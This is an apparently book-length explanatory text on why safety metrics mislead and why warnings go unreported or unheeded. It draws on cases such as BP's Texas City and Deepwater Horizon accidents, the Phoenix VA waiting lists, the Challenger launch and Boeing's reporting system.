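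The Baker Panel concluded that BP's executives had sincerely but wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. It added that BP was not unusual, since OSHA required companies to record injuries but had no equivalent requirement for process safety. OSHA also focused its own inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which CSB found had drawn attention away from sites at risk of rare disasters. CBS News reported that Richard Fairfax, OSHA's enforcement director, replied that the agency had gone to great effort to send its resources where it thought they should go.

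The wrong indicator was only part of the problem. BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 per cent in 1999, and it demanded another 25 per cent cut from their budgets for 2005. The Texas City manager won back less than half of the second cut. CSB concluded that cost-cutting had damaged process safety, but the Baker Panel said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. Better indicators would have made the danger harder to overlook, but refinery managers had already described it plainly to two executives. At a meeting in February 2005, they presented the Telos findings, the 2004 deaths and the poor completion rate for process-safety tasks.

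### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico with Deepwater Horizon, a rig hired from its owner, Transocean. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17, according to CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Executives from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time incidents, which are injuries that keep someone off work.

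CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) reproduces the safety figures BP compiled for the Gulf in 2009. There were no deaths, and none of BP's own employees missed a day of work because of an injury. By then BP was also counting some process-safety events, such as 26 losses of containment. But it reported no numbers for overdue inspections or assessments of major accident risk, and it had no indicator for well kicks.

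A kick is an unplanned flow of oil or gas into a well, and it can become a blowout if the crew does not notice it quickly and shut the well in. On 8 March 2010 the crew at Macondo took about 30 minutes to detect a kick, and 35 barrels flowed in. This was slow compared with 2009, when Transocean's crews caught 84 per cent of their kicks before the flow reached 20 barrels. BP studied the geology of the kick but not the delay in detecting it. The manager responsible for the well did not know that he had to enter the kick in BP's incident system. Six weeks after the kick, the well blew out. CSB suggests using the time taken to respond to kicks as a process-safety indicator. An organisation that tracked it would at least have had the slow response on 8 March to discuss.

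After the disaster, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told staff that injuries and deaths had been falling and that the accident was "a terrible exception to that trend". But the trend did not include the risk of a blowout, so the accident was not an exception to it. Transocean's directors seem to have reasoned similarly. They awarded top managers safety bonuses for the year of the disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

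The CSB lists other sites that had good injury records and then a major accident. A Phillips chemical plant had gone several million hours without a lost-time incident before explosions killed 23 workers in 1989. In 2010 a Tesoro refinery in Washington State won a national safety award a few weeks before a fire there killed seven. These cases show that a site with a good injury rate can still have a catastrophic lapse, so the injury rate is unsafe as the only measure. They don't show that injury rates and explosions are unrelated, because the list leaves out all the sites with good injury records that never exploded, and companies that are careful about preventing everyday injuries may well be more careful about preventing explosions too.

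### Davis-Besse

Injury rates are easy to criticise because nobody designed them to predict explosions. The indicators used at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio are harder to criticise on those grounds because they did concern the reactor. From 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) graded every plant green, white, yellow or red on measures that included unplanned shutdowns and leaks of cooling water, and Davis-Besse was green on all of them.

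In March 2002, during repairs, workers found a hole about the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had been seeping through a cracked nozzle for years and had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back water at very high pressure.

The leakage indicator accurately measured how much water the reactor was losing, and the leak was far too small to threaten the supply. But even a slow leak can corrode steel, and no indicator measured corrosion. The grades did not reflect other warning signs either. Staff had repeatedly changed air filters clogged with rust and boric acid, and they had left acid deposits on the lid after earlier shutdowns. The NRC had suspected cracked nozzles at plants of this type and wanted them inspected by the end of 2001, but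 it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002.

Afterwards the NRC ordered closer inspection of reactor lids, which would have found this hole but would not necessarily find the next problem that the indicators miss. In 2006 it also had its inspectors start assessing safety culture, meaning the habits and priorities that staff share, although these are much harder to grade than a leak.

### Process-safety indicators

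The oil industry's main response to Texas City was a new set of measures. In April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, a voluntary standard for refineries and petrochemical plants. It sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers:

- Tier 1 counts the most serious losses of containment, such as those that kill somebody or release a large quantity of a dangerous substance.
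- Tier 2 counts smaller losses of containment.
- Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure that goes outside its safe limit.
- Tier 4 covers the upkeep of the safety systems themselves, such as inspections done on time.

Companies publish their Tier 1 and 2 figures but mostly keep Tier 3 and 4 figures internal. Serious releases are rare at any one site, so a site's Tier 1 count is unreliable, like any rate based on a handful of events. Tiers 3 and 4 provide more data and earlier warning, but each company chooses its own measures for them, which makes comparison difficult.

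The Baker Panel had difficulty getting comparable figures for overdue inspections from BP's refineries because they counted them differently. Some counted each pipe system as one item, while others counted every point where an inspector should measure the pipe's thickness. The refinery at Whiting, Indiana, used both methods, and for 2004 it had 881 overdue items by one and 60,030 by the other. The refinery at Cherry Point, in Washington State, reported almost none, but the panel's consultants went there and found overdue inspections on several vessels and many pipes.

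A good indicator is also no use if nobody acts on it. BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, had 99 losses of containment in 2005, more than five times as many as the next worst of the four smaller refineries. In September 2022 a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caught fire there and killed two workers. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links the Toledo accident to the public lessons of Texas City, though the 17-year gap is too long to blame the same faults. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the same review credits the industry with progress, including developing and tracking safety indicators. Offshore drilling has moved more slowly. Ten years after Macondo, CSB officials Kulinowski and Kaszniak wrote in *After the spill* that the agency's recommendations had still not taken full effect.

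The obvious way to make managers act on an indicator is to pay them for it. Until 2003, the bonus formula at the Texas City refinery included the share of process-safety tasks completed. BP then removed this measure, and the share fell from 95 to 79 per cent. The refinery's process safety manager blamed the change, although budgets were also tight in those years. If he was right, the bonus had encouraged staff to do the work. It may also have encouraged them to record work they hadn't done, since the CSB found many safety tasks at Texas City that staff had marked as complete but never carried out.

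### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". He was thinking of the statistical links officials had come to rely on between money, interest rates and the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

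The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). His law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Under Goodhart's law, a number used as a target tends to stop conveying the information it once did, and this can happen without any dishonesty. Campbell's law adds that the work being measured may also get worse. Both laws describe tendencies, without specifying how strong the pressure must be or how fast the damage comes.

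English hospitals and ambulance services provide examples of most of the ways organisations bend numbers to meet targets. From 2001 the government gave each hospital trust zero to three stars, largely for meeting waiting-time targets, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars risked dismissal. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the results in *What's Measured is What Matters* (2006) and called the regime "targets and terror".

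Staff can meet a target by moving effort away from work the target doesn't measure. Bristol Eye Hospital had a target for new patients' first appointments but none for follow-ups, so it cancelled and postponed follow-ups. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost vision as a result. An auditor who checked the hospital's waiting times for new patients would have found them correct.

Another way to meet a target is to reclassify events. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and calls that dispatchers put in a lower category did not count towards that target. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent at some ambulance services to over 50 per cent at others. Some of that spread may have reflected honest differences of judgement, which makes reclassification hard to prove. Injury records have a similar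 weakness, because a cut closed with stitches is recordable but one covered with a plaster usually is not.

Falsification is a simpler way to meet a target. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times that were over eight minutes, and nurses at Stafford altered waiting times in a similar way. An audit can catch this if another record survives, such as a telephone log.

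Managers can also discourage people from making a record at all. This practice may be the hardest to detect, because it leaves no false entry for an auditor to find.

### The Phoenix veterans' hospital

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the largest hospital systems in the country. In 2011 it set a 14-day target for appointment waiting times and included the target in the assessments that helped decide managers' bonuses.

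The VA measured a patient's wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. If a veteran rang on 1 March asking to come as soon as possible, and the first free appointment was on 1 June, the wait was three months. But a clerk could look up the free appointment first, offer it, and enter 1 June as the desired date once the veteran had agreed. The computer then showed a wait of zero days. Clerks could also keep new patients off the official electronic waiting list, and then no wait appeared anywhere.

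Sam Foote, a doctor at the VA's Phoenix hospital, complained to the department's inspector general in late 2013 and retired that December. He then took his account to Congress and the press. In April 2014 CNN broadcast his allegation that as many as 40 veterans had died while waiting for care and that managers had hidden the delays with a secret list.

The inspector general's interim report of May 2014 compared the official waits with the actual waits of a sample of 226 veterans seeking a first primary care appointment.

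| Phoenix, first primary care appointment | Official figures | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

The inspectors also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the electronic list. The secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, resigned two days after the report came out.

Foote was right about the waiting times, but the evidence on deaths was less clear. In August 2014 the inspector general's final report identified 28 patients who had clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. The inspector general could not say conclusively that delay had caused any of the deaths. Critics thought that standard too strict, since doctors can seldom prove that a very ill patient would have lived with earlier treatment. Francis had been unable to estimate the number of avoidable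 deaths at Stafford because of the same difficulty.

Even before the audit, the official figures showed that the hospital had missed the target for 43 per cent of new patients. The falsification made a severe shortage of appointments look moderate and removed the evidence that the hospital would have needed to ask for more doctors.

### Bonuses for injury-free work

Many employers reward staff for going without recorded injuries. The reward may be a cash bonus, a raffle ticket or a meal for the whole team. A worker who sprains a wrist on the last day of the quarter can cost 40 colleagues their bonus by reporting the injury, and they will know who reported it.

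It is unclear how much the bonus affected the injury figures at Texas City. BP's internal investigators found no direct evidence of deliberate under-reporting, but thought the reward system might discourage people from reporting incidents. The refinery's 2005 safety plan, however, listed among its main risks that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The Baker Panel still accepted that personal safety at BP had improved significantly. Injuries may have fallen, but more slowly than the recorded rate.

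The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the wider evidence on safety incentive programmes in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). It estimated that a quarter of American manufacturers had such programmes. It found very little research on whether they suppress injury reports, and the few studies that had tested this found no effect. Experts and industry officials told the GAO that programmes based on injury rates could discourage reporting, and that rewarding safe behaviour, such as pointing out hazards, was less risky. The experts' view is plausible, and these studies are weak evidence against it because researchers usually rely on records that omit unreported injuries.

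OSHA's policy has gone back and forth. In a March 2012 memorandum, Fairfax warned that a prize for injury-free workers could amount to unlawful discrimination against those who reported an injury. A 2016 rule prohibited employers from penalising workers for reporting, and OSHA suggested in its explanation that withholding a bonus from workers who reported might count as a penalty. In October 2018 the agency said that the rule did not ban bonuses based on injury rates, provided that employers took steps to keep workers willing to report. Its examples included rewarding staff who identify hazards and training staff about their right to report. The compromise is reasonable in principle, but an inspector would find it hard to tell whether the steps had worked.

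### When the gains were real

Targets have also brought real improvements. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in English A&E departments stayed longer than four hours, according to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3 per cent did. Bevan and Hood accepted that the reported improvements were dramatic, but complained that nobody had audited the data well enough to know how much of the improvement was genuine.

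In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues tested the effect of the targets by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no star ratings or threats of dismissal. Long waits for planned operations fell in England relative to Scotland. In a later paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Propper and colleagues looked for signs that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely watched work or discharging patients in worse health, but found none.

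Another way is to check an outcome that the target does not reward. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye did this for the four-hour A&E limit in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018). Far more patients left just before the limit than a smooth spread of departure times would produce, so the target was plainly changing what doctors did, or at least what they recorded. The researchers estimated that the limit shortened the affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes. Hospitals admitted more of these patients to wards, some perhaps only to meet the limit, yet deaths among them fell by about 14 per cent. At least part of that gain must have been real, because whether a patient was alive a month later is much harder to falsify than a departure time.

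That result is an average for England and is compatible with what happened at Stafford, where nurses moved patients to wards before they had received their antibiotics. The limit seems to have saved lives in hospitals that met it by treating people faster, but to have endangered patients at Stafford, which had too few nurses to do that.

Phoenix had a similar shortage. The VA audited its hospitals across the country in June 2014, and 13 per cent of the scheduling staff it interviewed said they had been told to enter a false desired date. The audit concluded that the hospitals could not have met the 14-day target with the appointments they had. The VA then removed the target from its managers' performance plans.

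## Why staff stay silent and why warnings go unheeded

A false waiting time usually has at least one witness, the clerk or nurse who typed it in. Whether that person tells anyone depends largely on what they expect to happen next. A simple model treats the decision as a comparison, in which an employee speaks up if

p × V > q × C + e

Here p is the chance that speaking up changes something, V is how much the employee values that change, q is the chance of punishment, and C is how much the punishment would harm the employee. The trouble of speaking up at all, such as spending an hour on a form or having an awkward conversation, is e.

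Staff who are protected from punishment may still stay silent if they think reporting is futile. Suppose a nurse values safer staffing at 100 points, rates the harm of being punished at 200 and the trouble of writing a report at 2. If she gives the report a 30 per cent chance of working and a 10 per cent chance of getting her punished, its expected benefit is 30 points and its expected downside is 22, so she writes it. If the chance of success is only 10 per cent, she doesn't. Now suppose the hospital abolishes retaliation. The downside falls to 2 points, but if she thinks managers ignore 99 reports in 100, the expected benefit is only 1 point and she still keeps quiet.

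The model also shows why a danger that everybody knows about can go unreported. Each nurse considers how much her own report would add, and if five colleagues have seen the same thing, she may assume that one of them has already reported it.

The NHS (2026) published figures on both expectations from its annual staff survey, which 751,088 people at England's 206 trusts answered in late 2025.

| Share of NHS trust staff who agree | 2021 | 2025 |
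|---|---|---|
| Would feel secure raising unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| Confident the organisation would address it | 59.5% | 55.5% |
| Feel safe to speak up about anything | 62.1% | 60.3% |
| Confident the organisation would address it | 49.8% | 47.6% |

So at least 15 per cent of staff felt secure about reporting unsafe care but were not confident that anyone would deal with it. The National Guardian's Office had already called this difference the "action gap" in *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025). The true gap may be wider, because about half of the staff did not answer the survey, and people who have given up on being heard have little reason to respond.

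### Reluctance, fear and untested beliefs

People dislike passing on bad news even when they have nothing to lose by it. In a 1970 experiment, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser arranged for students to learn that another participant should ring home for either good or bad news. The students were more willing to pass on the good news. Rosen and Tesser called this the mum effect, as in "keeping mum". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they designed the experiment to rule out other motives, such as an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger.

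A later test also removed the face-to-face meeting. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if they had been lost. Strangers forwarded more of the cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The effect seems real but not universal, and forwarding a stranger's postcard is very different from a nurse reporting a concern to a manager.

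At work, the person who receives a warning often controls the pay and prospects of the person who gives it. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can then become normal across a whole organisation. *Sounds of Silence*, their own summary of the argument, traces this silence to managers who fear criticism, particularly from subordinates, and who believe that staff are self-interested and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Staff notice this hostility to criticism and warn each other. If someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may blame the objection, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. Managers may then take the silence for agreement. Morrison and Milliken built this theory from earlier research and offered little direct evidence of their own.

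For a closer look at individual decisions, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business degrees in a large American city. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The researchers sorted their reasons, and most people gave more than one:

| Feared or expected result of speaking | Share of the 40 |
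|---|---|
| Being labelled a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Damaged relationships | 27.5% |
| No change | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm to somebody else | 20% |

Formal retaliation ranked fourth among the reasons for staying silent. Being labelled a "troublemaker" can do as much harm, because colleagues stop sharing information with that person, whose work then suffers. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about a problem, 26 thought that colleagues knew about it too and were also uncomfortable raising it. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, many of whom worked in finance or consulting. The problem they most often kept quiet about was a colleague's or boss's poor performance, so the figures may not apply to a nurse who has seen a dangerous ward.

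Milliken and colleagues thought that the decision resembled the comparison of benefits and drawbacks described above, but that fear distorted it by bringing bad outcomes to mind. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argued that many employees hardly make this comparison at all and instead follow rules they have never tested. The researchers identified five such rules from interviews in a large corporation, followed by surveys: a boss will take criticism of a process personally, one needs solid data or a solution before speaking, one must not go over the boss's head, one must not embarrass the boss in public, and speaking up damages careers. These beliefs helped predict silence even after the researchers allowed for other known causes.

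Such a belief is hard to correct because staff who never speak up never find out whether their boss would have listened. It can also spread if new staff learn it from colleagues who have not tested it either. Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 67 organisations for *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* and found that members of the same team tended to hold similar beliefs about speaking up.

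Fear of retaliation has some basis in experience. The Institute of Business Ethics, in *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024), surveyed 12,000 employees in 16 countries, and a quarter had been aware of misconduct in the previous year. About two-thirds of those had reported it, and 46 per cent of those who reported it said they had suffered some disadvantage or retaliation. Fear for their jobs and doubt that anyone would act were equally common deterrents, at 34 per cent each. These are the employees' own accounts, and an investigator might not agree that every disadvantage was a penalty, but even if half of them were mistaken, the risk would be almost one in four. Staff under 35 were the most likely to report misconduct and the most likely to say they had suffered for it, which doesn't fit the common idea that junior people are the least likely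 to speak up.

An organisation also can't assume that outspoken staff are telling it everything. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that the correlation between speaking up and withholding concerns is only −0.15. For example, an employee may suggest changes to the rota every week but never report a surgeon who drinks. The paper's own meta-analysis of 84 studies, covering 34,975 people, found a correlation of 0.43 between silence and burnout. This may be because exhausted people give up on reporting, because keeping quiet is exhausting, or both.

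### How a spoken warning loses force

Cockpit recordings suggest that getting people to listen to safety concerns matters at least as much as getting people to voice them. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examines recordings from 1962 to 2018 of what crews said before accidents. According to a summary by Psych Safety, somebody voiced a concern in all but two of 172 accidents. Captains and other senior crew often dismissed the concern, particularly when it came from a junior, and juniors who got a poor response spoke up less afterwards.

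Those recordings come only from flights that ended in accidents, so they cannot show how often a captain listened and no accident followed. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) provides some evidence on this from 412 incidents of varying severity. When people responded properly to a concern, teams regained their understanding of the situation and the outcome tended to be less severe.

In a large organisation, a concern also has to pass through several layers of management. If four managers stand between a ward and the board, and each passes on 70 per cent of the serious warnings they receive, about 24 per cent will reach the board (0.7⁴). Those that do are often milder than the originals. "This seal may fail in the cold" can become "engineering is reviewing cold-weather performance", which is true but unlikely to alarm anyone. Milliken and colleagues reviewed several early studies which found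 that subordinates play down bad news when they report to superiors. Some found this most among ambitious staff who distrust their boss, though the results were inconsistent.

A manager can also respond to a warning about danger by focusing on the person who gave it instead of the danger. Morrison and Milliken describe managers who assume that staff oppose a change because it threatens them personally. Something similar happened at Stafford, where the trust treated Helene Donnelly's report of falsified waiting times as a disciplinary case against two ward sisters and did not settle whether its waiting-time figures were false.

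### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back into a gap.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA in a telephone conference against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. The forecast implied that the O-rings would be at about 29°F (−2°C). The engineers' best evidence was the 53-degree flight, after which the engineer Roger Boisjoly had found more soot behind an O-ring than after any other flight.

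The evidence had a hole in it, though. Soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, argued that the data did not show an effect of temperature. The engineers had put their charts together in a few hours, and none of the charts compared the temperatures of all the flights, including the ones that came back with undamaged seals. The full record for the flights whose boosters NASA had recovered looks like this:

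| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with heat damage or soot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| Above 65°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times. It is easier to choose a cutoff at the four coldest with hindsight, but the pattern is strong, and NASA and Thiokol already had all the data. The data could not show what would happen at 29°F, 24 degrees colder than any previous flight, and that uncertainty was itself a reason to wait.

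Thiokol asked for a break, which lasted about half an hour. The engineers repeated their objections. Then a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat" and think like a manager. Four managers, including Lund, approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

Boisjoly later testified that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. NASA normally made its contractors show that their equipment was ready to fly before a launch, but that night, he said, the engineers had to prove that it was not. The reversal probably decided the outcome, because the data were too thin to prove the launch either safe or unsafe.

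### Normalised deviance

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, reported in June 1986 and blamed a flawed decision process. In its view, Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer, and Marshall tended not to pass its problems up to higher management. The officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The commission also described pressure from an over-ambitious flight schedule.

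After years of archival research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found a long series of decisions that had each seemed reasonable, most of them supported by engineers, and no managers who had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. The design allowed no damage to the O-rings, but one came back eroded from the second shuttle flight in 1981. Engineers tested how much erosion a ring could survive, found a safety margin, and judged the risk acceptable. When worse damage appeared, they analysed it and accepted that too. In 1985 Marshall formally barred further launches until the problem was resolved, then waived the restriction before every flight. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a departure from the standard so often that it becomes the standard.

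The two accounts differ most over the night of the conference. The commission attributed Thiokol's change of mind to pressure from Marshall. Vaughan thought Mulloy was applying NASA's ordinary rule that technical claims need numbers behind them, and Thiokol's numbers were weak. Her account explains much better why capable engineers had approved earlier flights with a seal that was not working as designed. It is less convincing about that night, because demanding numbers guards against unsafe launches but becomes a hazard when the demand is made of people who want to stop one. Also, not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Boisjoly wrote to his managers in July 1985 that the seal problem could cost lives.

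The choice between them matters in practice because replacing bad managers will not help much if good ones would have drifted the same way. NASA replaced managers and rewrote procedures after 1986, yet the same problem recurred in 2003, which is good evidence for Vaughan's view. In January of that year, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, as foam had on many earlier flights. Managers treated it as a maintenance issue and turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage, and seven more astronauts died when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. The investigators drew on Vaughan's work and found that engineers had once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

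### Boeing's reporting system

Thiokol's engineers were able to make their case to NASA. Boeing's problem was more basic, because staff did not trust its formal reporting system, Speak Up. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture. The 24 experts who carried it out read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed more than 250 people. They reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a new 737 MAX in flight.

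The experts described a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Staff doubted that the reporting channels were open and free of retaliation, and changing procedures left many of them confused. Many preferred to tell their own manager, which may be quicker but often leaves no record and doesn't help when the manager is the problem.

The experts paid special attention to the Boeing employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). These employees can refuse to approve an aircraft that their employer wants to deliver. In a 2016 internal survey, later published by a congressional committee, 39 per cent of them reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing has since put them under separate management. The experts thought this an improvement but found that retaliation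 was still possible through pay and the order of lay-offs.

Boeing reported a steep rise in Speak Up submissions during 2024, which could reflect more trust, more problems, or more publicity for the system. In mid-2025 the FAA granted a three-year renewal of the company's authority to certify aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the doorway accident, wanted a further independent review of Boeing's safety culture. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million. It found, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the certifying staff to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule. The violations occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, so they don't show whether the changes since then have worked.

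### When the warning is wrong

Managers have some reason not to act on every warning. Many warnings are mistaken, some come out of personal quarrels, and people who study disasters mostly read the ones that turned out to be right. Even Stephen Bolsin, who was right about Bristol, had to withdraw one of his comparisons. Stopping a service can also do harm, as when a hospital closes a ward and its patients wait longer somewhere else.

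Suppose a factory receives 200 warnings a year, of which five are correct. Each stoppage costs £50,000, and each real hazard would cause £1 million of damage. Stopping for every warning would cost £10 million to prevent £5 million of damage, so a manager would be right to refuse. But checking every warning at £2,000 each would cost £400,000, and would pay for itself if it caught even one of the five real hazards.

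The sum changes when the possible loss is enormous. Stopping is worthwhile if

chance of disaster > cost of stopping ÷ cost of disaster

If a day's delay costs $1 million and a disaster would cost $3 billion, a manager should stop for any risk above 1 in 3,000. A manager who waits for proof, or even until disaster is likely, waits far too long. Mulloy might have replied that the real cost was more than one day's delay, because a 53-degree rule would have grounded the shuttle for many winter days. That was a good reason to debate the rule later. NASA had already called off the previous day's launch because of a faulty hatch handle and high winds, so another day's delay was evidently acceptable.

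### Rejection and suppression

Managers must turn down many warnings, so a refusal alone is not evidence of suppression. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) separate declining from dismissal in their classification of responses to safety concerns. They count declining as a form of action, alongside doing what the speaker asked, and group dismissal with token listening, in which the listener only appears to engage. The outside investigator who upheld the complaints about Ward 3 at Stafford met with token listening, receiving a letter of thanks but no effective action.

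Outsiders can find it hard to tell a considered refusal from a dismissal, but three things help. The first is a written record of the reasons, including the evidence on the other side, so that someone can later check them against what happened. The second is a decision-maker who is not responsible for the schedule and does not manage the person who raised the concern. The third is an appeal process that can change the decision before it takes effect. A manager who provides all three may still be wrong, but one who refuses to write down a reason or penalises the employee for appealing is suppressing the concern, even if the concern later proves mistaken.

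The Challenger decision met part of this standard. Thiokol faxed NASA a signed page of technical reasons for launching, but the page did not mention that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Nobody independent judged the dispute, and no one from NASA's safety staff took part in the conference. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval and kept arguing after the decision, but the NASA managers he argued with did not tell the officials in charge of the launch about the dispute. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

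## What a low number of reports means

When a nurse decides not to report a patient's fall, the hospital loses a warning, and its count of falls also drops by one. On average, the count follows a simple identity:

reported harms = actual harms × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the chance that somebody reports and records a harm that has occurred. Suppose 10 patients on a ward come to harm in a year and staff report 6 of the cases, a reporting probability of 60 per cent. The next year 20 patients come to harm, but a new manager scolds people who file forms, and staff report only 5 cases, or 25 per cent. The number of reports has fallen by a sixth, which looks like an improvement, even though twice as many patients came to harm.

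We can't tell from those five reports how many patients the ward harmed, because the number of reports depends on both the number harmed and the share of cases reported, and we know neither. The ward might have harmed 5 patients and reported every case, or 20 and reported a quarter, or 50 and reported a tenth. Confidence intervals and funnel plots don't help, because they allow for chance but not for missing reports. Ten years of data would give a steadier rate, but the unreported cases would still be missing from it.

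The same problem can both increase the number of incidents and reduce the share that staff report. A ward short of nurses will probably have more falls, and its nurses will have less time to report them. At Stafford, incident reporting in A&E declined while the department had far too few senior doctors.

Injuries can also go unreported at more than one stage. Washington State University's *Accident Under Reporting and Safety Climate* distinguishes workers who don't tell their employer about an injury from employers who don't tell the regulator. If workers report 60 per cent of injuries and employers pass on half of those, only 30 per cent reach the official statistics.

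### Nursing units with more recorded errors

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) is the best-known evidence that good teams can have worse error figures. Edmondson expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two American teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists filled in a survey about their unit.

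The detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days, and it tended to be higher in units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74). A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. The manager of the most open unit called a "nonpunitive environment" essential. A nurse in the most authoritarian unit, who had hurt a patient, said her manager had made her feel "on trial".

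Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were more willing to report errors. In support of this, coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that also showed up in charts. If well-led units had made more errors, more errors should have appeared in their charts too. However, with only eight units, the gap between the correlations could be chance. Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not separate actual errors from detected ones, so the study can't show whether the units that were more willing to report were safer.

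Her later research developed the idea as psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors or raise problems without being punished. Good teams don't always record more errors, however. In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe studied 78 units and found that the combination of safety-minded habits and a trusted manager was associated with fewer reported errors. Both results fit the identity. If a good manager halves the number of errors and doubles the probability of reporting them, the number of reports stays the same. Otherwise, it rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

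### Injuries missing from the log

Construction allows a more direct test because insurers keep a second set of injury records. In 2008 Tahira Probst and two colleagues studied 37 companies whose 2,400 workers were building a semiconductor factory. As Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013) explain in *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*, Probst's team compared the injury log that federal law requires with the injuries reported to the site's insurance programme. The team also measured each company's safety climate, which is roughly how seriously staff think their employer takes safety.

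*Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* reports that companies with a poor safety climate left 81 per cent of eligible injuries out of the log, compared with 47 per cent at companies with a good one. For every 100 eligible injuries, the first group logged 19 and the second logged 53. A company with a poor climate could therefore have had more than two and a half times as many injuries as one with a good climate and still have logged fewer.

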